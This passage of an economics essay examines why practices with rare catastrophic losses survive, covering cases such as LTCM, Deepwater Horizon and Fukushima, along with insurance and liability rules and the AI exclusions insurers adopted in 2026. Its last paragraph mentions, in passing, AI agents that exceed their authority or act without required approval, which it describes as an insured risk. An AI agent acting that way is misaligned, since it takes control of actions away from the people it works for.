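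The same habit later causes panic. In the extreme case, an investor who gives the neglected outcome no weight ignores bad news until there is more than one piece for every 24 pieces of good news, and then treats the loss as certain. Gennaioli and colleagues use this to explain why investors stayed calm after the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008 but panicked after Lehman Brothers failed that September. This pattern also suggests that investors may avoid a practice too strongly just after a disaster, then return to it when good news resumes.

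Data from banks support part of this account. *Imperfect Expectations in Loan Loss Forecasts* (Bhojraj, Kleymenova and colleagues, 2025) finds, using confidential filings with American bank supervisors, that banks overreact to current conditions when they forecast loan losses.

A practice can also return with a different danger. Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny (2011), in *Neglected risks, financial innovation, and financial fragility*, describe how banks twice turned pools of mortgages into substitutes for government bonds. In the early 1990s, interest rates fell sharply, homeowners repaid their loans early, and the securities lost much of their value. In 2007 the problem was default, which someone who had learned to watch only for early repayment would have missed.

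### How long a crisis is remembered

Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel studied American households surveyed between 1960 and 2007. People who had lived through poor share returns were less willing to take financial risks and less likely to own shares. Recent returns mattered most, but returns from decades earlier still had some effect.

Justin Gallagher found that the number of flood insurance policies in an American community rises by about 9% in the year after a flood there and returns to its previous level within about a decade. In communities that were not flooded but shared a television market with one that was, the increase was about a third as large. If firms learn in the same way, they will learn much less from a competitor's disaster than from their own, and a firm ruined by its own disaster cannot use what it learned.

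Surviving a disaster can make people more willing to take risks. Gennaro Bernile, Vineet Bhagwat and Raghavendra Rau found that chief executives who had lived through natural disasters with moderate death tolls ran their companies more aggressively, while those who had seen the worst disasters were more cautious.

Organizations may learn even less than their managers. In an earlier study, Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz found that banks whose shares did badly in the 1998 financial crisis also tended to do badly in the crisis that began in 2007. Having the same chief executive in both crises did not explain the pattern, so something in the way these banks did business seems to have persisted after the losses and after the people responsible had left.

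### John Meriwether's funds

John Meriwether, a former head of bond trading at Salomon Brothers, opened Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) in 1994. Two of his partners, Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, won the Nobel prize in economics in 1997. The fund looked for pairs of similar securities with slightly different prices, then bought the cheaper one in each pair and bet against the other. Each trade earned very little, so the fund borrowed more than $25 for every dollar of capital. It returned about 43% in 1995, 41% in 1996 and 17% in 1997, after fees.

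By 1998, traders at banks had copied many of the positions held by the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM). When Russia defaulted on its domestic debt that August, they all tried to sell at once, and the price differences they had bet would shrink grew instead. LTCM lost about $4.6 billion in a few months, roughly nine-tenths of its capital. In September, 14 banks and brokers agreed to put in $3.6 billion at a meeting arranged by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and they later wound the fund down.

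Meriwether opened a new firm, JWM Partners, in 1999. It followed a similar strategy with less borrowing, reportedly about $15 for every dollar of capital, and grew from about $250 million to about $3 billion. Its main fund lost 44% between September 2007 and February 2009, and Meriwether closed it in the summer of 2009. He started a third firm the following year.

Investors backed the second firm even though LTCM's collapse was recent and famous, so forgetting can't explain their decision. Some of LTCM's early investors had still made money overall, since the fund had returned about $2.7 billion to them at the end of 1997. Others may have concluded that the strategy was sound but the borrowing excessive. That view is reasonable, because an exposed practice can be worth using on a smaller scale. The second firm's loss was about half as large as LTCM's, but it was still large enough to end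 the fund.

### Volatility products before and after February 2018

A similar practice returned in products for ordinary investors. The VIX is an index that uses option prices to measure how much investors expect the S&P 500 to fluctuate. Traders can bet on its future level through contracts called VIX futures. Betting that their price will fall is a way of selling insurance against a crash, as selling put options is.

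Credit Suisse issued an exchange-traded note (ETN) with the ticker symbol XIV that let anyone make this bet through a normal brokerage account. Each day its value changed by the opposite of the percentage change in VIX futures, so a doubling in one day would wipe it out. The note's price rose by more than 180% in 2017, a gain that could easily be mistaken for alpha. Credit Suisse warned buyers in the prospectus that the "long term expected value of your ETNs is zero".

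On 5 February 2018, the S&P 500 fell 4.1% and the VIX jumped from about 17 to 37. Products like XIV had to buy VIX futures after a rise to keep their exposure constant, and their late-day purchases pushed futures prices even higher. XIV lost about 96% of its value, and Credit Suisse closed it that month.

ProShares kept a similar fund open but halved its exposure, so the same jump in futures would cost investors about 48%. In March 2022, another firm, Volatility Shares, launched a fund that again offered the full opposite of the daily change in futures. It uses an average price over the last 15 minutes of trading to avoid a rush of purchases at the close. This addresses one cause of the 2018 collapse, but a large enough jump could still destroy most of the fund's value.

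The full-strength product returned after four years, when most investors could still remember the collapse. Its designers had a specific explanation of what had gone wrong and a plausible remedy. After a disaster, people may change the details of a practice rather than abandon it.

### Practices that disappeared

Some dangerous practices did end, but any list of them is bound to be incomplete because a practice that disappeared quietly after its first disaster is easy to overlook.

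German companies kept flying passenger airships filled with hydrogen after the British airship R101 crashed in 1930, killing 48 people and ending Britain's airship programme. The Hindenburg fire of 1937 killed 36 people and ended passenger flights with hydrogen. Two years later, Pan American was carrying passengers across the Atlantic by flying boat. Airship travel stopped so suddenly because of the fire, but competition from faster aircraft helps explain why nobody revived it.

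Auction-rate securities disappeared because buyers refused to return. These were long-term bonds that investors could normally sell at regular auctions, and brokers often recommended them as nearly equivalent to cash. In February 2008 the dealers stopped buying what other investors didn't want, most auctions failed, and a market of about $330 billion froze. A new bond of this kind would attract buyers only if they expected others to bid at the next auction. Money market funds also depended on confidence, and in September 2008 investors withdrew hundreds of billions of dollars after one fund's shares fell below their promised value of a dollar. But according to Gennaioli and colleagues' 2011 article, government guarantees saved that industry.

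Legislation ended the use of single-hulled oil tankers. They were cheaper to build than ships with a second hull around the cargo, and most voyages ended safely. After the Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Congress required double hulls on new tankers and set deadlines for retiring the old ones, with the final deadline in 2015. Shipowners had to comply whether or not they remembered the accident.

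In all three cases, something made the practice unattractive or impossible in ordinary years, so its disappearance did not depend on people continuing to fear another disaster. In the copying model, this reduces c instead of relying on h.

A rule that a firm imposes on itself is easier to abandon than one imposed from outside. In the fourteenth century, Edward III of England defaulted and ruined the three largest banks of Florence. The Medici knew the danger and later strictly banned lending to sovereigns in the agreements that set up their branches. As Guttentag and Herring recount, they then made exceptions, lent heavily to Edward IV of England and Charles the Bold of Burgundy, and suffered defaults that contributed to their bank's decline.

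## Whether firms survive their own catastrophes

Many firms survive their disasters, unlike the Florentine banks that lent to Edward III. Exxon still reported a profit for 1989, the year the Exxon Valdez ran aground. If firms stay open after a practice causes rare catastrophic losses, closures cannot remove that practice from the industry. It therefore matters how often catastrophes close firms and who pays for the losses when firms survive.

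### Five outcomes

| Outcome | What happens to the business | Who bears most of the firm's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidation | It stops, and a liquidator sells the assets | Owners, creditors and employees |
| Sale | A buyer takes it over, usually cheaply | The old owners, and sometimes creditors |
| Bankruptcy with continued operation | It keeps running while a court holds off creditors | Owners, whose stakes shrink or vanish, and creditors who accept less than the firm owes them |
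| State rescue | A government supplies money or guarantees | Taxpayers or customers, and owners if the state takes shares |
| Recovery under the same owners | The firm pays its costs and carries on | Owners, through lower dividends and share prices, and insurers |

In every case, the people harmed by the disaster bear whatever the firm doesn't pay.

Liquidation comes closest to the selection that Alchian described, although employees may take a practice to their next employer. If the firm is sold, the new owner decides whether to keep the practice. Bankruptcy settles who owns the firm and who gets paid, but daily operations may hardly change. A firm that recovers or is rescued can usually continue the practice unless regulators, new managers or worried owners stop it.

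### Share prices after disasters

Most systematic studies of corporate disasters measure share prices rather than whether firms close. In an *event study*, researchers use the rest of the market's movements to estimate how a firm's share price would have moved without the event, and attribute the difference between the actual and estimated movements to the event.

Knight and Pretty (1999), in *Corporate Catastrophes, Stock Returns, and Trading Volume*, used this method on 15 major disasters. Whether a firm had catastrophe insurance made little difference to its share returns. They suggested that a disaster leads investors to re-evaluate the firm's managers, for better or worse. According to an Oxford briefing cited by Diamond in *Insurance not the disaster cure-all*, firms that later recovered lost about 5% of their value at first, but by the 50th trading day were worth 5% more than before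 the disaster. The others lost about 11% at first and almost 15% over the following year.

Deborah Pretty later collected a much larger sample for the insurance broker Aon. The resulting report, *Respecting the Grey Swan*, covers 300 crises over 40 years, including explosions, air crashes, frauds and cyberattacks. After a year, the firms had lost an average of 8% of their value relative to the market. The loss on the worst day of that year averaged 26%, and in 36 of the 300 cases it was more than half.

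The report divides the firms into 93 winners, which gained 21% on average over the year, and 207 losers, which lost 21%. It attributes the difference largely to preparation and leadership, but sorting firms by their results would produce a gap even if crises had no effect. If share prices moved at random with a yearly volatility of 30%, the winners would gain about 24% on average and the losers would lost about 24%. The number of losers is better evidence that crises do damage, because chance alone would put only about half of the firms in that group. But an earlier sample of 125 crises split almost evenly, into 61 winners and 64 losers (Pretty, 2018, *Reputation Risk in the Cyber Age*).

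Industrial accidents usually have little effect on a company's market value. In *How Does the Stock Market Respond to Chemical Disasters?*, Capelle-Blancard and Laguna (2010) studied 64 explosions at the plants and refineries of 38 listed companies between 1990 and 2005. The companies lost an average of 1.3% of their market value over two days. Share prices fell after about three-quarters of the accidents, but only ten of the falls were too large to attribute to normal fluctuations. Accidents that released toxic chemicals cost shareholders a further 12% over six months. The worst disasters cause much larger losses. Capelle-Blancard and Laguna cite first-month losses of 12% for Exxon after the Valdez spill and 30% for Union Carbide after the gas leak at Bhopal in India.

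The evidence on air crashes is weaker. Oxford Metrica's *Protecting Value in the Face of Mass Fatality Events* (2005) found that airlines' shares fell at first, and that within about three months the share prices of airlines that recovered had diverged from those of airlines that didn't. It also reported that airlines that hired Kenyon, a disaster-response company, outperformed the others by 40% after a year. That comparison covers only 12 listed firms, and Kenyon supported the study. Airlines that hire specialists may also be better managed in other ways.

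Data breaches also seem to do limited damage to large companies. In *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks*, Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2021) found significant losses when attackers obtained customers' financial information. A presentation of the research by Kamiya, Kim and colleagues (2020) described 307 attacks on 224 American firms between 2005 and 2017. Of the 165 attacks for which they could measure the share-price reaction, the 118 that exposed financial information reduced market value by 1.1% over three days. The other 47 reduced it by 0.2%, which could easily be chance.

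Over the three years after an attack that exposed financial information, the firms' sales growth was 3.2 percentage points lower than expected from similar firms. Their credit ratings fell by about a third of a step. For 21 attacks with known costs, the direct expenses were well under a tenth of the fall in market value. Kamiya and colleagues interpret the rest of the fall as a sign that customers and investors had learned something bad about the firm's risks. But this calculation includes only attacks after which the shares fell, so it probably exaggerates the gap.

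### The firms missing from the samples

These studies mostly exclude the firms that a disaster is most likely to close. Capelle-Blancard and Laguna began with about 200 explosions and dropped two-thirds because no listed company was involved. Some had happened at state-owned companies and others at illegal factories. Oxford Metrica started with 22 air disasters but left out three privately owned airlines, six national carriers and one firm that had since gone bankrupt. Kamiya, Kang and colleagues noted in *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?* (2018), an earlier version of the cyberattack research, that almost none of the attacked firms had trouble raising money.

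Suppose disasters strike 60 listed firms and 40 small private ones, closing two of the listed firms and 20 of the private ones. A study of the listed firms alone would find that 3% closed, when 22% of the whole group did.

Lists of famous cases have the same problem. People remember Exxon partly because it still exists to be blamed. Far fewer remember SE Fireworks, a small Dutch company whose depot in Enschede exploded in May 2000, killing 23 people, injuring more than 900 and destroying a neighbourhood. The company never resumed business. Nobody seems to have systematic figures on how often small firms close after causing a disaster, so the evidence supports conclusions mainly about large ones.

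### Nine cases compared

For large firms, we can at least compare the cost of a disaster with the capital available to absorb it. The ratios below are rough. Most divide costs that accumulated over several years by the firm's book equity (its assets minus its debts) shortly before the disaster.

| Firm and disaster | Cost as a share of capital | Outcome | Owners | Managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
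| TEPCO, Fukushima nuclear accident, 2011 | 860% (¥21.5 trillion of ¥2.5 trillion) | State rescue | Kept a minority of the votes | President resigned |
| Barings, unauthorized trading, 1995 | About 200% (£827 million) | Sale for £1 | Lost everything | Top managers left |
| PG&E, California wildfires, 2017–18 | 130% ($25.5 billion of $19 billion) | Bankruptcy with continued operation | Kept reduced stakes | Chief executive left |
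| BP, Deepwater Horizon oil spill, 2010 | 64% ($65 billion of $102 billion) | Recovery | Kept the firm | Chief executive left |
| Knight Capital, software error, 2012 | 29% ($440 million of $1.5 billion) | Private rescue, then sale | Kept under a third | Chief executive stayed until the sale |
| Exxon, Valdez oil spill, 1989 | 13% ($4.3 billion of $32 billion) | Recovery | Kept the firm | Chief executive stayed |
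| Union Carbide, Bhopal gas leak, 1984 | 10% ($470 million of $4.9 billion) | Recovery | Kept the firm until a sale in 2001 | Chief executive retired in 1986 |
| Boeing, two 737 MAX crashes, 2018–19 | 8% of market value ($18.6 billion of $240 billion) | Recovery | Kept the firm | Chief executive resigned |
| Arthur Andersen, Enron audit, 2002 | Close to zero | Closure | Partners lost their stakes | Many moved to rivals |

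Boeing's entry uses market value because years of share buybacks had left the company with book equity of only about $0.4 billion. Its costs were more than 40 times that amount.

With the exposed firm's numbers, the cautious firm grows faster only if a tail loss exceeds about 74% of capital. TEPCO, Barings and PG&E lost more than that, and none recovered under its old owners without a rescue or court protection. BP, Exxon, Union Carbide and Boeing lost less, by the measures in the table, and stayed in business. But Knight Capital lost its independence after a much smaller loss, and Arthur Andersen closed after a negligible one. Nine well-known cases cannot establish a rule, and the threshold only compares growth rates and does not test solvency.

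The threshold also depends on how much the practice earns in ordinary years. A firm that grows by 8% in those years and loses 13% of its capital once in 50 years has a long-run growth rate of about 7.5%, compared with 5% for the cautious firm. But skimping on the safety of a tanker fleet could hardly add three percentage points to the growth of a company as large as Exxon. If it added only 0.3 points, a loss of about 9% would cancel the benefit. Exxon and Union Carbide may therefore have survived disasters caused by practices that were bad for their long-run growth. In such cases, closure does not remove the practice, and growth slows too little for a competitor to notice.

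### Money at the right moment

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, shows why the ratio to book equity can mislead. On 1 August 2012, its new trading software accidentally reactivated old code and sent out a large number of unwanted orders. Srivastava and Sah (2026) write in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* that the error cost $440 million in 45 minutes and nearly exhausted the firm's capital. Knight still had about $1 billion of book equity, but it had entered the summer with only about $365 million in cash. A broker needs cash every day, and its customers can send their orders elsewhere within minutes.

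Within a week of the loss, investors put $400 million into Knight in exchange for a claim on about 70% of the company. The trading firm Getco bought Knight the following year, ending its independence. Automated trading continued at the merged company and throughout the industry.

Boeing had almost no equity but could still borrow. In 2020 it raised $25 billion in a single bond sale, even though the pandemic had stopped most air travel. Investors knew that airlines had ordered thousands of its aircraft and could not easily get them from anyone else. But Aon estimates that a year after the second crash, the crisis had cost shareholders about $125 billion, half of Boeing's value. By the end of that year, 9 March 2020, fear of the pandemic was already hurting companies that depend on air travel, so it probably caused some of the loss.

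### Size and diversification

BP could pay for the Deepwater Horizon disaster because its other businesses kept earning money. The explosion killed 11 workers and caused the largest marine oil spill in American history. BP charged $40.9 billion against its profits in 2010, but its loss for the year was only $3.7 billion. It also suspended its dividend and sold oilfields and other assets for tens of billions of dollars, which a company with one well could not have done.

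The same protection works on a smaller scale. The British online grocer Ocado lost about a tenth of its capacity in 2019 when a fire destroyed its most automated warehouse, but it had three others and its insurer paid promptly. Knight and Pretty's finding that insurance matters little to share prices is therefore weak evidence about a firm with one warehouse, which might reopen only if its insurer pays promptly.

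Similar control failures can destroy one bank but not another. Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, ruined Barings by secretly betting on Japanese shares while also running the office that recorded his trades. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion on another trader's unauthorized bets. The loss was far larger than Leeson's but less than a fifth of the bank's equity, and Société Générale raised new capital and remained independent. Barings' collapse gave every bank a reason to separate trading from record-keeping, but weak controls persisted in the industry.

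Pretty found that size does not protect shareholders from losing a large percentage of their investment. This is compatible with large firms surviving more often, because a company can lose a third of its market value without running short of cash. Size helps much less if the possible loss grows with the firm, as a bank's loan losses do.

### Whether customers leave

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had 85,000 employees. It had audited the energy company Enron, which collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts, and Andersen's staff had destroyed Enron documents. Prosecutors charged the firm in March 2002, and clients began leaving before any verdict. A jury convicted it in June. The fine was only $500,000, but the firm stopped auditing American public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, when little of the firm remained.

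An audit is valuable mainly because investors trust the auditor's name. Andersen had little else to sell, and its clients could switch to a competitor, often keeping the same audit staff. In 2000, Andersen earned more from Enron for consulting and other services than for its audit. Congress restricted the sale of such services to audit clients in 2002, since the other large accounting firms had similar arrangements and would have continued them after Andersen collapsed.

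Evidence on fines suggests that customers are important. John Armour and his co-authors found that when regulators announced penalties, reputational damage reduced a firm's market value by an average of ten times the penalty. This happened only when the misconduct harmed people who dealt with the firm, such as customers and investors. When it harmed others, share prices, if anything, rose slightly after the announcement.

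The distinction comes from fines rather than disasters, but it fits several of the cases. Most of Bhopal's thousands of victims lived near the plant and bought nothing from Union Carbide. Exxon's spill ruined fishermen, but motorists kept buying its petrol. The initial fall in both companies' shares probably reflected expected legal costs more than lost sales. Union Carbide eventually paid $470 million, a small sum for the number of people killed and injured. Its ratio of 10% measures that payment and is a poor guide to the size of the disaster.

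Passengers can easily switch airlines after a disaster. Pan Am stopped flying in December 1991, three years after a bomb on one of its aircraft killed 270 people on board and in the Scottish town of Lockerbie. *Measuring the effect* (Kippenberger, 1999) compares the share prices of Pan Am and Union Carbide and concludes that firms are less likely to recover when many people die and the managers seem to be at fault. Pan Am had been losing money for years before the bombing, and fuel prices rose sharply before its bankruptcy, so Lockerbie was only one cause of its failure.

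### When the state needs the firm

PG&E and TEPCO supply electricity to millions of people who could not easily switch to another network, so both governments had a strong reason to keep the companies running, however large the claims against them.

PG&E, a Californian utility, filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 after its equipment started a series of wildfires, including one that killed 85 people in and around Paradise. The company kept delivering power throughout the case and settled the main claims for $25.5 billion. Of that, $13.5 billion went to fire victims, about half of it in PG&E shares, which made them part-owners of the company. California also set up a fund for future wildfire claims, and electricity customers provide about half of the money. PG&E now cuts off power in dangerous weather and has begun burying lines, but its equipment started another enormous fire in 2021.

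According to Aon, TEPCO dismissed as unrealistic a 2008 estimate that a tsunami could reach 10 metres at its Fukushima plant, and planned for at most 5.7 metres. The wave that disabled the plant's backup generators in March 2011 was about 13 metres high. TEPCO could not plausibly have held enough in reserve to cover the cost of the disaster. The Japanese government took a majority of the voting rights in 2012 and arranged financing for compensation, part of which other utilities and their customers repay. Japan's new nuclear regulator imposed stricter rules on every plant, and these changed industry practice more than TEPCO's losses did.

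When bad loans in Argentina nearly bankrupted Barings in 1890, the Bank of England organized a fund to guarantee its debts because it feared a wider panic. When Barings failed in 1995, the Bank looked for private buyers but refused to commit public money because it judged that other banks could cope with the failure. The Dutch bank ING bought Barings, and depositors lost nothing. The charitable foundation that owned most of the shares lost the most.

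The terms of a rescue determine how much it weakens selection. In 2008 the American government saved the insurer AIG, which had promised to cover losses on securities backed by mortgages. The government took almost 80% of the company, so shareholders lost heavily, but AIG's trading partners received everything it had promised them. If lenders and trading partners expect to be protected in this way, they have little reason to charge a risky firm more. The firm's low financing costs then help it outgrow cautious competitors in ordinary years, even if its owners eventually lose most of their money.

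### What survivors change

Some firms that survive a disaster learn from it. Kamiya and colleagues found that after a cyberattack exposed financial information, boards became 19 percentage points more likely to monitor risk across the whole firm. Bonuses fell by five percentage points as a share of the chief executive's pay, and firms replaced some stock options with shares, which gives executives less reason to take risks. Competitors' shares also fell by about 0.4%, so investors treated the attack as news about the industry.

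Committees and pay are easier to change than the way a large company works. In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 170. Investigators criticized the company's cost-cutting and weak attention to major hazards. BP replaced managers and promised to put safety first, but the Deepwater Horizon disaster followed five years later, and investigators again found serious failures in managing risk. The two accidents had different technical causes, so it would be too simple to blame one practice for both.

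The Brazilian mining company Vale is a clearer example. In November 2015, a dam holding back mining waste collapsed at Mariana and killed 19 people. The dam belonged to Samarco, which Vale owned jointly with another mining company, BHP Billiton. Both owners survived, and Vale continued to own dams of the same "upstream" type, in which each new section of wall rests partly on the waste behind it. In January 2019, one of these collapsed at Brumadinho and killed 270 people, most of them Vale's employees and contractors. Four days later, Vale announced that it would decommission all its dams of the upstream type, which Chile and Peru had already banned. Its chief executive stepped down, and the company set aside $7 billion.

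## How insurance and liability charge for rare losses in advance

Vale paid for the danger of its upstream dams mainly after they had collapsed. An insurer that charged for that danger every year would have made such dams more expensive while they were still standing, and a mining company with safer dams would have benefited before any disaster. Whether a yearly charge favours the cautious firm depends on its size and whose losses it covers.

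### What a fair premium does

Suppose an insurer promises to restore the exposed firm to where an ordinary year would have left it if a tail loss occurs. A firm that starts with 100 ends an ordinary year with 108 and a tail-loss year with 10, so the insurer pays 98 after a tail loss. With a 2% chance of paying, the fair premium is 0.02 × 98 = 1.96. The firm then grows by 8 − 1.96 = 6.04% every year, whether or not a tail loss occurs.

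Fair insurance therefore helps the exposed practice, because a firm using it can then grow at its mean return. The cautious firm grows more slowly, at 5%, and falls permanently behind.

The cautious firm does better than a fully insured exposed firm only if the premium exceeds 3 points, about 1.5 times the fair price. Insurers have expenses and want a profit, so they could charge that much, but they would have to pay out less than about 65% of their premiums in claims. Even then, the exposed firm could insure only part of the loss. If full cover costs 3 points, insuring about 62% of the loss is equivalent to putting 38% of the firm's capital into the exposed practice and running the rest cautiously, and gives long-run growth of 5.23%. The cautious firm does better than the exposed firm at every level of cover only if full cover costs more than about 3.4 points.

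The result changes if a tail loss also harms people outside the firm. Suppose that harm equals the firm's capital each time, and the firm must insure against it too. The premium then rises by 0.02 × 100 = 2 points.

| What the exposed firm insures | Growth in an ordinary year | Result in a year with a tail loss | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and it owes outsiders for their harm | 8% | Ruin | – |
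| Harm to outsiders only | 6% | −92% | 0.66% |
| Its own loss only, and it owes outsiders nothing | 6.04% | 6.04% | 6.04% |
| Both | 4.04% | 4.04% | 4.04% |

A firm that insures both grows more slowly than the cautious firm from the first year. The two would grow at the same rate if the harm to outsiders were 52% of the firm's capital.

Insuring only the harm to outsiders leaves the exposed firm one percentage point ahead of its cautious rival in ordinary years. But the firm would then need 243 years instead of 82 to grow tenfold relative to that rival, and its chance of doing so before a tail loss drops from 19% to under 1%.

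Managers may not want insurance that would help their firm, because it can reduce their bonuses. The manager's bonus is a fifth of any return above 5%. If the firm fully insured its own loss, that bonus would fall in an ordinary year from 0.6% of the firm's capital to 0.21%.

### Firms that cannot pay

The exposed firm has little reason to insure outsiders' losses voluntarily. It has only 10 left after a tail loss, so outsiders who lose 100 in total can collect at most 10, and limited liability protects its shareholders from paying the rest. Liability therefore costs the firm an average of 0.2 points a year instead of 2.

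Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed how this affects behaviour. A person with assets of $30,000 treats liability for $100,000 exactly as he would treat liability for $30,000. Let x be the cost of his precautions, p(x) the chance of an accident, H the harm and A his assets. Society does best if he minimizes

x + p(x) × H.

If he is liable for every accident he causes, a rule called *strict liability*, and A is less than H, he roughly minimizes

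x + p(x) × A

and chooses a smaller x. Under a *negligence* rule he owes nothing if he took proper care, which can make even a poor person careful.

Suppose a yearly inspection costs $500 and reduces the chance of a $100,000 accident from 2% to 1%.

| Expected yearly cost | Without the inspection | With the inspection |
|---|---|---|
| To everyone together | $2,000 | $1,500 |
| To an owner with $30,000, under strict liability | $600 | $800 |
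| To the same owner, under negligence | $600 | $500 |

The inspection is worth its cost, but the owner skips it under strict liability. Under a negligence rule he pays for it, because the inspection frees him from all liability. An owner with less than $25,000 would skip it under either rule.

Judgment-proof firms also take up activities they should avoid. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage, because it weighs the plant's benefits against a possible loss of only $100 million.

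Such firms also tend to buy too little insurance. Full cover for the owner with $30,000 would cost $2,000 a year at a fair price if he skipped the inspection, and $1,400 of that would pay for harm his victims would otherwise bear. Shavell proves that under strict liability, an owner whose assets are smaller than the harm never buys liability cover if he cares only about his average wealth. If he dislikes risk, he buys it only when his assets exceed a certain level.

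### Compulsory cover and capital requirements

A government can instead require firms to carry this insurance, as most American states do for drivers. The exposed firm would then have to pay the extra 2 points or give up the practice.

The effect of insurance on precautions depends on whether the insurer can check for them. If it can verify the inspection, it will charge $1,000 with one and $2,000 without, so the owner will spend $500 on an inspection to save $1,000 on the premium. If it cannot check, the premium is the same either way, and a fully insured owner has no financial reason to inspect. This weakening of incentives is called *moral hazard*. Shavell describes a utility worth $200 million that must carry $1 billion of insurance. Without it, the utility would have its own $200 million at stake and might train its operators better.

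*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) considers letting only firms with enough assets take part, as an alternative to requiring insurance. An asset requirement keeps out those with the least to lose. It doesn't weaken anyone's incentive to take care, so it can be better than compulsory insurance when insurers cannot observe care. But it also excludes people who should take part. For example, a chemical plant could cause millions of dollars in damage even though its expected damage is only $100,000, and an owner willing to pay that $100,000 may not have millions. Shavell finds that the best requirement is always lower than the full harm.

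Capital requirements can also make a risky practice less profitable in ordinary years. Suppose the exposed firm must hold 100 in government bonds for every 100 in its business, so that it can pay outsiders after a disaster. If the bonds yield 2%, its total capital grows by 5%, the average of the business's 8% and the bonds' 2%, which is no faster than the cautious firm's. Banking regulators set capital requirements in proportion to a bank's assets, so the reserve has to grow with the possible losses.

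Other remedies do not rely only on the firm's own assets. Courts can sometimes make a parent company pay for harm caused by its subsidiary (*piercing the corporate veil*) or hold an employer responsible for harm caused by its staff. Governments can also regulate safety directly or prosecute managers. Shavell notes that safety rules do not make a firm pay for the harm it still causes after complying, so it may still do too much of a dangerous activity.

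### Whether insurers reduce risk

Insurers pay for losses, so they have reason to prevent them. They can inspect a plant, refuse a high-risk customer, or make the policyholder bear part of each loss. They can also learn about a hazard faster than any one customer can, because an insurer of 1,000 exposed firms sees about 20 tail losses a year if the losses are independent.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) summarizes a long dispute about how well insurance regulates risk. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue point to insurers that enforced safety codes, paid for safety research, and lobbied for stricter regulation. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz point to insurers that underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information. Both sides accept that insurance sometimes reduces harm overall.

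Studies of two familiar risks reached opposite results. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White studied underground fuel tanks in Michigan and found that leaks fell by more than 20% after owners had to rely on private insurance instead of a state fund that paid for cleanup. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia studied car insurance across the United States and found that traffic deaths rose as more drivers became insured. The difference fits Shavell's argument, since an insurer can easily check a tank's age and type but has more trouble checking how someone drives. Neither study concerns a loss that comes once in 50 years, where an insurer gets little feedback about whether its inspections work.

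Trout expects insurers to help most with catastrophic accidents that harm people other than the firm's customers. Customers punish a firm for selling them a dangerous product, so liability and insurance have less to correct when the harm falls on customers. He also thinks insurers will not produce the full benefit for advanced AI unless governments intervene. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance but did not fund the research.

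An insurer that ignores differences in risk can make matters worse. Suppose half of its customers are exposed and half are cautious, and it charges all of them the average cost of 0.98 points to cover the firm's own loss. The exposed firms grow by 7.02% and the cautious ones by 4.02%. The exposed firms still grow three points faster, and tail losses no longer set them back. The cautious firms would do better to cancel their cover, which would leave the exposed firms paying the full cost of their own losses.

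Something similar may be happening with AI. Insurers call cover *silent* when an older policy neither includes nor excludes a risk its writers did not consider. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, the broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is covered this way. An insurer that does not ask how a customer uses AI cannot offer a lower premium for careful use.

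### The exclusion forms of January 2026

Most insurers first respond to silent cover by clarifying the wording or excluding the risk. Many American insurers use standard forms written by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. New ISO forms that took effect in January 2026 let insurers exclude generative AI from commercial general liability policies, which pay when a business injures people or damages their property.

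*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three optional AI exclusion forms. Form CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 excludes injury and damage under the part of a policy that covers products and completed work. Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion* quotes a definition of generative AI that includes any system that is trained on data and can create text or code, which would probably include most current AI agents.

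The exclusion can apply even if AI played only a small part in the work. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes gives the example of a builder who uses AI only for one estimate. If that estimate contributes to a later accident, the insurer may refuse the claim.

Three large insurers, AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American, asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard corporate policies, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. Berkley's proposed wording would bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions.

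It is much harder to find out how many businesses have lost cover. The insurance marketplace Trades Coverage found 4,078 state filing records for generative AI exclusions by the end of July 2026, up from none in mid-2025, and 2,369 were already in force. But a record in force only means that an insurer may use the form in that state. AIG says it adopts ISO's standard forms automatically. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to insurers, also distinguishes filing from use in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026). A lawyer told Jergler that how widely insurers use the exclusions may stay unknown until policies come up for renewal.

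The count also leaves out insurers that do not have to file their forms with the states. Nobody appears to have published the most important figure, the share of policies that contain an exclusion. Brokers are also resisting exclusions. Marsh, the largest, wrote to insurers that they would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to look elsewhere.

An insurer that excludes a risk does not charge for it in advance either. The firm pays nothing for the risk in ordinary years and bears the whole loss in a bad one, as it would without insurance. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* warns that firms would also lose the chance to earn a lower premium through safer practice.

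### Specialist policies and cyber cover

A few insurers do sell cover for AI losses, and they examine closely what they insure. Armilla, a specialist that works with insurers at Lloyd's of London, tests a customer's model before covering it and declines anything related to medical diagnosis or mental health, according to Newsmax. QBE covers fines under the European Union's AI Act, but only for firms that can show that they comply with its governance rules. Cowbell plans to offer smaller American firms a policy from January 2027 for AI agents that exceed their authority or act without a required approval, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*.

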